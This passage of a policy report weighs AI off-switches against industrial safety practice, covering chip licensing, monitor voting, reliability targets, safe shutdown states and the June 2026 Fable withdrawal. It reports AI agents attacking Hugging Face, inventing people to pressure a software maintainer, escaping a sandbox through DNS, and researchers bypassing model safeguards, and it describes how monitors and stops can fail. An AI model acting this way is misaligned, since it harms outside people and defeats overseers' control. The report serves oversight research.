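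| | CNAS (2024) | Petrie's firmware design (2024) | Petrie's embedded design (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip checks | That its firmware is current and, where required, its operating licence too | A signed licence made out to that chip and not used before | A signed reply to each block's random number |
| Who issues the licence | The manufacturer or a regulator | A regulator, preferably not the manufacturer | Left open; perhaps a regulator or a group of countries |
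| How often | Periodically | After a set number of clock cycles | About daily, with licences that may last for days |
| What exists | Many of the parts, in chips already on sale | Apparently all the essential security features, on the H100 | Standard circuit components, but no finished chip |
| What needs hardening | Resistance to physical tampering | The same, plus secure memory for recording used licences | The blocks, the supply chain and the storage of the secret keys |

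A chip can keep running until its current licence runs out, so withholding new licences may not stop it quickly. The example licence in Petrie's firmware paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A week-long licence issued on 8 July, when OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet, would have outlasted their attack on Hugging Face. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more.

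The licence also shows only that the owner has permission, not that the work is safe. OpenAI would presumably have held valid licences in July. Petrie suggests that later versions could authorise only particular models or tasks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. It rates cloud companies' power to suspend a customer's account as deployable now, and licensing built on the security features of commercial chips as near-term. It places off-switches embedded in the chip under research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) similarly rates controls at the data centre, but not those in the hardware, as highly ready.

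Tampering is the main technical obstacle. Commercial chips protect cloud customers from one another, but they don't protect the chip itself from an owner with a laboratory. Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But Ansari also argues that imperfect protection is enough if tampering costs a company more than complying would, and if a government that tampers leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

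CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Older chips would still work without a licence. An off-switch mandate passed soon would therefore have to rely on credentials, harnesses and cloud accounts.

### Voting between sensors

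A system that stops whenever a signal fails will sometimes stop unnecessarily. Engineers limit these spurious trips by having several sensors vote. If either of two sensors can trip the reactor (one out of two), a dangerous temperature seldom goes unnoticed, but a fault in either sensor stops the plant. If both must agree (two out of two), spurious trips become rare, but one failed sensor disables the protection. *Safety instrumented functions and systems*, a textbook chapter, uses "dependability" for tripping when there is danger and "security" for avoiding spurious trips. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree provides a good deal of both.

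The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Monitors needed for a stop | Missed, per 1,000 dangerous sessions | Spurious stops, per million harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 100 | 10,000 |
| One out of two | 10 | 19,900 |
| Two out of two | 190 | 100 |
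| Two out of three | 28 | 298 |

The last row counts the cases in which at least two of the three monitors make the same error:

missed: (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 0.028

spurious: (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ = 0.000298

A two-out-of-three vote among monitors misses fewer real problems and raises fewer false alarms than a single monitor, but only if the monitors' errors are independent. A vote among three copies of Anthropic's monitoring would still have missed the 20 simulated attacks that the monitoring never caught.

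Voting may work better for heartbeats, because network connections are easier to keep independent than the judgments of AI models. If the connection to a single sender is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the agent stops for nearly nine hours a year. If there are three senders on independent connections, and the agent runs while at least two heartbeats arrive, it stops for about a minute and a half a year. An attacker would have to block two connections to stop the agent, and an agent trying to stay on would have to forge two signals.

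Voting also matters if governments issue chip licences jointly. Ansari describes a proposal to require approval from every government in a group, or from a majority of them. If all must approve, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. A majority rule prevents that, but a government that sees a danger first has to persuade others before the chips stop.

### What a false stop costs

Some industrial equipment supplies so many other processes that a spurious trip can spread to them. Gould (2025), in *Revamps 2025 Issue*, describes a refinery project in which a loss of steam could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns. The design uses a delayed trip on equipment that cools the steam with a water spray. At 280 °C a timer starts, giving the control system time to increase the spray and bring the steam back to its normal 230 °C. The equipment shuts down only if the steam is still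 too hot when the timer runs out. A higher set point covers a total loss of spray water. The delay counts towards the process safety time, which limits how long it can be.

A widely used AI model is like the refinery's steam supply. If 10,000 businesses each lost $2,000 for every hour without the model, a four-hour false stop would cost them $80 million. A default-off design that caused one such stop a year would have to prevent at least $80 million of expected harm a year to be worthwhile, for example by removing a 1 per cent annual chance of an $8 billion disaster. For the valve-buying agent, ten false stops a year at $200 each would cost $2,000, so the design would break even if it prevented one $10,000 loss every five years.

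There is little direct evidence of how much harm stopping an AI system does. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is the obvious example, but it probably understates that harm. Perez notes that the company had released the public model only three days earlier, so few businesses could have come to rely on it.

A default of off also gives attackers a new way to cause an outage. They can block the signal that keeps the model running instead of breaking into its servers. To counter this, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. But a longer licence delays a legitimate stop. If a chip renews a seven-day licence every day, it always has at least six days left. An attacker would have to block renewals for at least six days to stop it, and a regulator that refused to renew would have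 to wait just as long.

Attackers could also target the authoriser. Petrie warns that someone who destroyed every copy of the secret keys would permanently disable the chips, and someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Even a well-guarded authoriser would have great power over everyone who uses the chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because many countries would refuse to let a foreign government have the power to switch off their computers.

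### Which systems should default to off?

The case for default-off is strongest for an agent that could do serious damage quickly, that few other people rely on, and that can be stopped safely. OpenAI's hacking tests in July fit this description. A false stop would have wasted some computing time and annoyed a few researchers. If the agents' access had expired every few hours unless a named employee renewed it, someone would also have had to decide repeatedly whether the test should continue. This might not have prevented the attack, because staff had already let the test go on after the June alert, and people who renew a permission every day soon do it without thinking. But the agents would have lost their access on any night or weekend when nobody renewed it.

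A general service has more reason to keep running when its signal is lost. Most of its users are doing harmless work, a false stop interrupts all of them at once, and the signal that keeps it running becomes an attractive target for attackers. Such a service can stay on by default while the dangerous agents that use it stop when their own signals are lost. If an agent's credentials expire when its monitor stops sending signals, that agent stops without interrupting the model's other customers.

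The service would still need a working shutdown command, and for that the fire-water pumps are a better model than the feed valve. The service's operator could send a harmless test message along the shutdown path every minute, raise an alarm when one fails to arrive, keep a second path ready and regularly stop a few servers for practice. H.R. 9917 requires none of these measures. A regulator could add them, along with a repair deadline like the refinery's timer. If the operator had not restored a broken shutdown path within, say, an hour, it would have to stop accepting new agent tasks until it had.

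## Can an AI off-switch be given a reliability target?

A company that tests its shutdown path every minute will eventually find it broken. Plant engineers decide in advance how often a shutdown path may fail. They start from the accident rate they can tolerate and work back to a reliability target for each layer of protection. H.R. 9917 contains no such target, and nobody has yet collected all the inputs needed to calculate one for AI.

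### From tolerable accidents to a target

Suppose some fault overheats the imaginary reactor once a year, and its owner can tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The layers of protection together may then fail on one demand in 10,000:

combined PFD = tolerable accident rate ÷ demand rate = 0.0001 ÷ 1 = 0.0001

The designer divides this figure among the layers. The operator, who mishandles one alarm in ten, accounts for 0.1. The designer might cautiously assign the relief system another 0.1, since the one in Louisville was a quarter of the required size. That leaves 0.01 for the safety instrumented system (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001), provided the three layers fail independently. A PFD of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the designer would specify SIL 2.

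| SIL | PFD | Fails once in | Failure-free trials needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands | 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 30,000 |

These bands apply to functions with no more than one demand a year. IEC 61508 rates functions with more frequent demands by their dangerous failures per hour.

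The tolerable accident rate has to come from outside engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They report a judgment that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. If the public took the same view of the reactor, its owner could tolerate only one explosion in a million years, and the safety instrumented system would have to meet SIL 4. H.R. 9917 doesn't state how many covered incidents a year would be acceptable.

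### Meeting the target

The PFD of the reactor's shutdown system depends on how often hidden dangerous faults arise and how often the company tests for them. Suppose two arise per million hours, and the company tests once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. Just before the next one it is about 0.0175. The average is half of that:

average PFD ≈ ½ × 0.000002 × 8,760 ≈ 0.009

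This is just inside SIL 2. If the company tested only every two years, the average would rise to 0.0175, which is SIL 1.

Software is much cheaper to test than a valve, so an AI off-switch can be tested more often. Suppose a stop path breaks once in 10,000 hours, 50 times as often as the reactor's system. If the operator tests it daily and repairs it at once, its average PFD is ½ × 0.0001 × 24 = 0.0012, about one-seventh of the reactor's.

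The formula covers only random hardware failure, such as a spring that corrodes or a relay that burns out. Systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or maintenance. If the designer sets the trip at 190 °C when the calculation gave 187 °C, the trip will come too late in every fast runaway, even with a new valve. An annual test of the valve would not reveal the mistake.

Software has only systematic failures because code does not wear out. IEC 61508 therefore also covers how a company develops its software, with stricter demands on reviews, testing and documentation at higher SILs. Aviation takes a similar approach. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety specification, even though the checks consist mainly of code review, automated analysis and testing. The failures that did occur came from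 the requirements, which in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor.

This approach depends on engineers understanding how the software works, and nobody understands a trained model in that way. Developers therefore have to test the model from outside, for example by red-teaming, and Bloomfield and Rushby say such methods "deliver very low confidence". They also argue that more effort with ordinary methods won't provide enough confidence, because critical systems need different methods of development.

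The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to address the problem. TR 5469, a technical report they published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, and the second with additional measures. For the third, no sufficient measures are known. The report is only guidance, but ISO and IEC have since been drafting a specification, TS 22440, that is meant to add requirements. Existing standards already apply to an off-switch built from conventional software, but a monitor based on a large language model seems to belong in the third class for now.

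### How often would anyone need the switch?

A target also needs a demand rate. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came close to producing one by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which it ran seven models on a hacking challenge a total of 122 times. AISI left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

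Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Customers do not get these models with the filters off, and they seldom ask for a break-in. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means. The agents were also not told to leave outsiders alone.

The figure also mostly reflects one model, so it doesn't describe a typical one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and was responsible for nine of the ten. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35 and was responsible for one, and the other five models were responsible for none. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

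OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, in which Astra's behaviour reached severity 3 about once in 1,600 tasks, is closer to ordinary work. It was still a simulation, and it covered only one kind of task inside one company. The choice between such figures matters enormously. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day and can tolerate ten dangerous sessions a year that nobody stops:

| Assumed share of dangerous sessions | Dangerous sessions a year | PFD needed | SIL |
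|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in a million (the earlier invented figure) | 3,650 | 0.003 | 2 |
| One in 1,600 (OpenAI's replay) | 228,000 | 0.00004 | 4 |
| Ten in 122 (AISI's exercise) | 30 million | 0.0000003 | Beyond SIL 4 |

(With this many demands IEC 61508 would use hourly rates, so the SILs are only a comparison.)

Better figures should be possible. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It could publish how many sessions it monitored and how many it had to stop, although the second figure would leave out whatever the monitors missed.

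### What trials can show

If a switch passes every trial, a simple rule shows how much that proves. Suppose it really fails once in 100 orders. The chance that it passes 300 trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An assessor who sees 300 passes can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true PFD is below 0.01. This is called the rule of three, because the limit is always about three divided by the number of trials:

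PFD limit at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ number of failure-free trials

A run of 3,000 passes without a failure supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.001. A single failure weakens the evidence, and the assessor then needs about 475 trials to support a PFD below 0.01.

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, showed that testing alone cannot establish very high reliability. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor has no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is about even. The most critical aircraft functions must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and a billion hours (114,000 years) of testing without a failure would not establish that with much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but is not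 enough to make up the difference. For an off-switch, a target of one failure in 1,000 shutdown orders is well within what testing can support.

The rule holds only if each trial resembles a real demand and the system stays the same. AI companies can usually run enough trials, because they can run thousands in parallel. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with Astra. If a stop had worked in every one of them, the rule would support a PFD below 0.00006. But that figure would apply only to demands that arise in similar tasks. An agent halfway through an ordinary programming job may be much easier to stop than one that has found a second set of credentials.

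Models also change too often for evidence about them to accumulate. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and Astra in September, and by November it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If a realistic drill takes a team half a day, 300 drills take 150 working days, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Trials of a switch that works without the model's cooperation stay valid when the model changes, which is another reason to keep the switch separate from the model.

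### A target for the mechanism

OpenAI already has a mechanism that could meet such a target. On 9 November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job on its research systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job includes this number in every request it sends to a model.
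3. The inference server checks with Control Room before it answers.
4. Once a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, every server refuses its requests.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests, so the stop has the same fail-safe default as the reactor's feed valve.

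OpenAI put the check in the inference servers because research code changes constantly and many teams write it. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the servers run a small number of uniform programs. This uniformity also makes Control Room a good candidate for a reliability target, since it is conventional software and the same trial can test it for every model. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own program may keep running after the stop, but it gets no more output from a model.

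A reliability target would need a probability, such as 999 successful stops in 1,000 orders, as well as the 35-second time limit. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of the jobs it has stopped. OpenAI could easily produce this evidence by running drills on ordinary jobs. At 100 a day, 3,000 drills would take a month. But the drills would miss an important weakness, because they would not include any server that somebody started without Control Room. OpenAI says it continuously searches for such servers, and an assessor would want to know how often it finds one.

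### Detection and decision

The shutdown mechanism is only the last step, after detection and the decision to stop. In September, an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot from its sandbox by exploiting weak filtering of DNS traffic, the lookups that match web addresses to machines. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, and staff were unsure whether to stop the run. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room might have fixed the failed automatic stop, but it would not have settled the staff's doubts.

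At AISI the weak point was detection. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed them only on the last day, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, so a better stop mechanism could have saved at most an hour.

Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous session in ten and the switch fails once in 1,000 orders. Together they fail about once in ten:

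1 − (0.9 × 0.999) = 0.1009

A switch ten times as reliable would reduce the overall probability of failure only to 0.1001. In a plant, a SIL covers the whole function from the sensor to the valve, so neither version would qualify even for SIL 1. A company that advertised a "SIL 3 off-switch" based on its stop mechanism alone would mislead people, unless a person or regulator had already decided to stop the system and the mechanism only had to carry out that decision.

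OpenAI also sets its targets for the earlier steps as times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to check it. If both steps take the full time, Control Room's 35 seconds make up about 1 per cent of the total. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so better detection could be expensive.

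A company can measure how many planted attacks its monitor catches, as Anthropic did with 40 simulated attacks. The result is useful for comparing monitors, but it is a PFD only if real attacks resemble the planted ones, and nobody can sample future attacks. A PFD for the model's own behaviour is even harder to defend, because it assumes that failures occur at a stable rate, which would not hold for a model that could choose when to misbehave.

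A company can sometimes avoid estimating the probability of an accident by showing that the accident cannot happen. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core lacks enough of the right material. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. OpenAI now says that it should train frontier models without live internet access, which would support a similar argument. The DNS incident shows how such an argument can fail, since the sandbox was also supposed to cut the agent off from the internet.

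### Arguing that the switch is good enough

Industries that cannot rely on a single number use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a safety case for the valve-buying agent, the claim might be that its owner can cut off its purchases within four minutes in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts, and the evidence might be 3,000 successful drills.

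Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose safety cases, warn that people who write them tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. They recommend attaching explicit doubts to each claim. For example, a reviewer might object that the agent could have a second credential that no drill had covered. The company would then have to show that this was impossible or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what was measured from what people want to know. The drills measure how often the owner can stop a well-behaved agent, so the company still has to explain why the result should hold for a misbehaving one.

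On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company called this an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Six weeks later, when it announced Control Room, OpenAI said that every research job running agents had to have an approved safety case. These documents are unlikely to meet the standard it had called aspirational.

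OpenAI's process also keeps the approval inside the company. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. An outside assessor would have less reason to accept a weak argument, and could check the switch without understanding the model.

A regulator could therefore set a target for the shutdown mechanism now, such as failing to stop a job within a fixed time in no more than one of 1,000 stop orders, and require new trials whenever the switch changes. It could also require companies to report how many planted attacks their monitors miss, without converting the result into a safety integrity level (SIL). The regulator or an independent assessor should choose which jobs to stop in the trials, give the company no notice, and look for servers missing from the company's list.

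## Is there a safe state for a stopped AI system?

Control Room can cut off an OpenAI research job within 35 seconds, but that figure measures only how fast the job loses access to its model. The job may still do harm after that, or stopping it may break something else. In an industrial plant, an emergency shutdown succeeds only if it brings the process to a safe state, and switching everything off is often the wrong way to do that.

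### When "off" is dangerous

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. Each has a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | The agent loses its credentials or its model at once |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then lose power | The harness completes or records the current step, then loses its credentials |
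| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | The session pauses, but its credentials stay valid |

Category 1 exists because some machines need power to stop. If a motor also acts as the brake on a heavy spinning drum, for example, cutting its power makes the drum coast for longer. According to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, designers choose between the categories by assessing each machine's risks. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, accepts categories 0 and 1 for a dangerous situation but rules out category 2. By that standard, pausing a dangerous agent's session isn't enough, because the agent can carry on with valid credentials as soon as the pause ends.

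Shutting down a chemical plant safely often takes several steps in the right order. Cutting all power to the imaginary reactor would close the feed valve as intended, but it would also stop the cooling pump and the stirrer while the material in the vessel kept reacting. A safer sequence closes the feed, keeps stirring and cooling while the inhibitor works, and stops the pumps only when the contents are cold. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and warns that an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. A nuclear reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces roughly 200 megawatts just after a scram, so it still needs cooling.

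An aircraft in flight has no safe off state, so its designers make some functions fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. A fail-operational automatic landing system can lose one part just above the runway and still land the aircraft with the rest. A simpler design, called fail-passive, disconnects after a fault without disturbing the flight path and leaves the landing to the pilot, which is safe only if the pilot is ready to take over.

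### A three-part test for AI

A stopped AI system is in a safe state if stopping it ends the hazard, creates no new hazard and leaves a situation that people can maintain. Even an off-switch that works perfectly does not guarantee any of these conditions.

Halting inference may not end the hazard, because some of what the agent started can continue without the model. The agent may have scheduled an ordinary program to run every night, or sent a supplier an instruction to carry out next week. Perez mentions agents that sell off an investment portfolio or erase a file system, and the harm in those cases may be complete before anyone reacts. *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, an older publication from the US standards agency NIST, covers a similar problem in linked machines, where a stop may also have to reach equipment upstream and downstream. For an agent, the harness would have to keep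 a list of scheduled jobs and outstanding instructions so that somebody can cancel them.

Whether the halt creates a new hazard depends on who relies on the system. If the valve-buying agent stops, an employee can order valves by hand. If a hospital uses the same model to sort test results by urgency, a halt leaves the urgent results mixed with the routine ones until staff sort them.

Keeping an AI system halted is easy in one respect, because a file of weights needs no cooling. But anyone with access can load the file again or run a copy elsewhere, and a harness that gets no reply will often keep sending requests. If 5,000 requests pile up during a halt, they may all run when the service returns, including some that no longer make sense. According to NIST, an emergency stop on a machine must stay in force until someone specifically overrides it, and releasing the button must not restart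 the machine. An operator of AI agents could apply the same principle by clearing the queue and having a named person approve each restart.

### Halfway through a batch of payments

Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 invoices of $400 each, one every two seconds. Its owner orders a stop after the agent sends payment 601 but before the bank replies.

An immediate halt leaves 600 invoices paid, 399 unpaid and one in doubt. If an employee later reruns the whole batch, the company pays at least 600 suppliers twice, at a cost of $240,000. If the employee resumes at payment 601, the one in doubt, the company may pay that supplier twice, and skipping to 602 may leave the supplier unpaid.

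In a controlled wind-down, the harness blocks new payments, waits up to ten seconds for the bank's reply, records the result and then gives up its credentials. The owner gets an exact list of what the company has paid. Letting the agent finish the batch would be far riskier, because it would take another 13 minutes and send almost $160,000 more.

Rollback means undoing what the agent has done. The company usually can't reverse a completed bank transfer by itself, so it would have to ask 601 suppliers to return the money. If a system allows cancellations, each one is a new action that needs valid credentials, just as the drum's brake needs power.

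The same choices arise if the agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. Halting a small migration may do no damage, because a database can group changes into a transaction, which it either completes or discards as a whole. A large migration usually takes many transactions, and a halt between them can leave the records split between the two databases.

| | Payments | Database migration | Main drawback |
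|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | 600 paid, 399 unpaid, one in doubt | Records split between two databases | Somebody may resume from the wrong place |
| Controlled wind-down | 601 paid, 399 unpaid | Records split, with a note of where the agent stopped | The harness keeps its access for a few more seconds |
| Rollback | Requests to 601 suppliers to return the money | Old database restored from that morning's backup | Legitimate work done since the backup may disappear |

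For both tasks, a short wind-down is usually best, provided the harness runs it. If the agent ran it, the stop would depend on the agent's cooperation. The wind-down also needs a time limit, like the delayed power cut that wenglor describes for category 1 stops. If the owner suspects that the agent has tampered with the harness, an immediate halt is safer, even though it may leave one payment in doubt.

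Preparation can make even an immediate halt fairly harmless. If every payment carries a unique number and the bank refuses to process the same number twice, an employee can safely rerun the batch. If the old database keeps serving customers until someone has checked the new one, the company has a working database whenever the agent stops. Perez discusses a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues for a model that ranks a stop command above every other objective. They concede that it works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

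### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic's customers had little chance to prepare in June 2026. On 9 June the company released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

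On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, the government phoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

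The models were still running when those 90 minutes ended. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. AI Central's *Grounded*, a newsletter, reports that by 9:59 pm requests to the models returned an error directing users to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic took about four and a half hours to carry out the order. Some reports, including NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, treat the phone call and the written order as one event.

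Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Perez points out that existing AI stop provisions almost entirely omit this kind of staged return, in which access depends on evidence.

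For users, the withdrawal was close to a category 0 stop. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day. A halt partway through such a job could have left the code half converted.

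The more alarming accounts were predictions. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning about far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks. But Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that Indian companies had only recently begun to experiment with Fable. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would be a much harder test.

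The halt lasted almost three weeks, but it is doubtful that it ended the hazard. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, many found the same software flaws as Fable, and all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research. An official replied that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so were not national security threats.

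The halt may also have created a small new hazard by taking Mythos 5 away from people who were using it defensively. Anthropic says about 50 organisations had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. They presumably kept access to that version, since the company said its other models were unaffected.

### Could a kill switch cause the disaster?

Critics of off-switch mandates fear a much worse version of what happened in June. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses H.R. 9917 as bad policy inspired by science fiction. Shutting down even one model would be dangerous if many essential services depended on it.

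Suppose 200 hospitals each lose their AI sorting tool for four hours a year, at unrelated times. On average, fewer than one in 2,000 hospitals is without the tool at any moment, and a hospital in difficulty can send patients to its neighbours. If all 200 use the same model and a regulator stops it for four hours, the total outage is still 800 hospital-hours, but neighbours can't help because they have all lost the tool too. Small organisations may be especially exposed. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models.

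Services that rely on an AI model would still depend on it if it had no off-switch. A fire, a cyberattack or the developer's bankruptcy could also take the model away, and the June withdrawal did not require a kill-switch law. A hospital that can't cope with a deliberate halt would have the same trouble with an accidental one. But the critics are right that a mandate adds another cause of outages, so whoever writes one should have to plan for the services that a stop would interrupt.

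A developer can avoid a full shutdown where a milder measure would work. O'Brien and colleagues list four alternatives: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, and prohibiting certain uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, agents built on a model are stealing trade secrets and destabilising a small country. The developer limits the number of requests per hour but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance. It then contacts safety-critical customers without an exemption to discuss alternative systems.

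An exemption for hospitals works well if the danger comes from criminals using other accounts. It could be disastrous if the model itself is sabotaging the systems it runs, because the exempt customers have the most to lose. The developer must also be able to sort its customers as the restriction requires. In June Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so a written order that covered only foreign nationals cut off everyone.

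Falling back to an earlier model keeps the service running with less capability. Anthropic now automatically sends individual requests that Fable's filter blocks to Opus 4.8. But the older model may have the same fault. Opus 4.8 and other models found the same flaws that Fable did, so a regulator that wanted to stop that capability everywhere would have had to withdraw the fallback too. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that organisations should look for alternative models and avoid depending on one provider. An alternative also needs enough spare computing power for everyone who switches to it on the same day.

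The remaining fallback is for people to do the work, as in a fail-passive landing. A hospital could test this by switching off its sorting tool for 72 hours and measuring how long staff take to regain control, how many urgent results they miss and how many employees have practised working without it. The test carries some risk, so the hospital should begin with a simulation and keep the tool ready to switch back on. If staff can't do the work safely, the hospital should either use a fail-operational design, with a second model that a fault in the first would not affect, or not depend on AI for that task.

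### Who decides what counts as safe?

The EU AI Act does not define the "safe state" in which high-risk systems must be able to halt. It leaves much of its detail to technical standards and European Commission guidance, which could supply a definition.

Machinery standards let the designer choose a type of stop to suit the risks, within general rules such as the one against automatic restarts, rather than prescribing one safe state for every machine. This approach could also work for AI. A regulator could require each AI provider to declare what must stop, what must continue, how long the halt can last and who may end it. The provider and the business using the system would then test the declaration together by halting the system during real tasks.

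The declaration could be short for software that ranks job applicants, one of the Act's high-risk uses. If the system stops after ranking 300 of 500 people, the employer's software must hold any scheduled rejection letters, and recruiters must assess the other 200 before the hiring deadline.

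## What does a stop reach when an AI system is copied or distributed?

Whether a stop order reaches every copy of an AI system depends on who holds the copies. A chemical plant is easy to find and stop because it stands in one place and has one owner. Software that ranks job applicants for one employer is also easy to find and stop. But a model's weights can run in thousands of places at once, and different companies may control them.

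### Who holds the copies

| How the system runs | Who could stop it | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One company serves the model from many data centres | That company, with a single order | Servers missing from its list, and anything customers' harnesses have already started |
| Several cloud companies host the model | Each host, for its own servers | The model at every host that has not acted |
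| An agent's parts belong to different firms | Each firm, for its own part | The other parts, which may find a replacement for the missing one |
| The weights are public or stolen | Whoever runs each copy, or the company that rents them the computer | Every other copy |

A model that one company serves from its own data centres is most like an industrial plant, because the company knows where its servers are and employs the people who run them.

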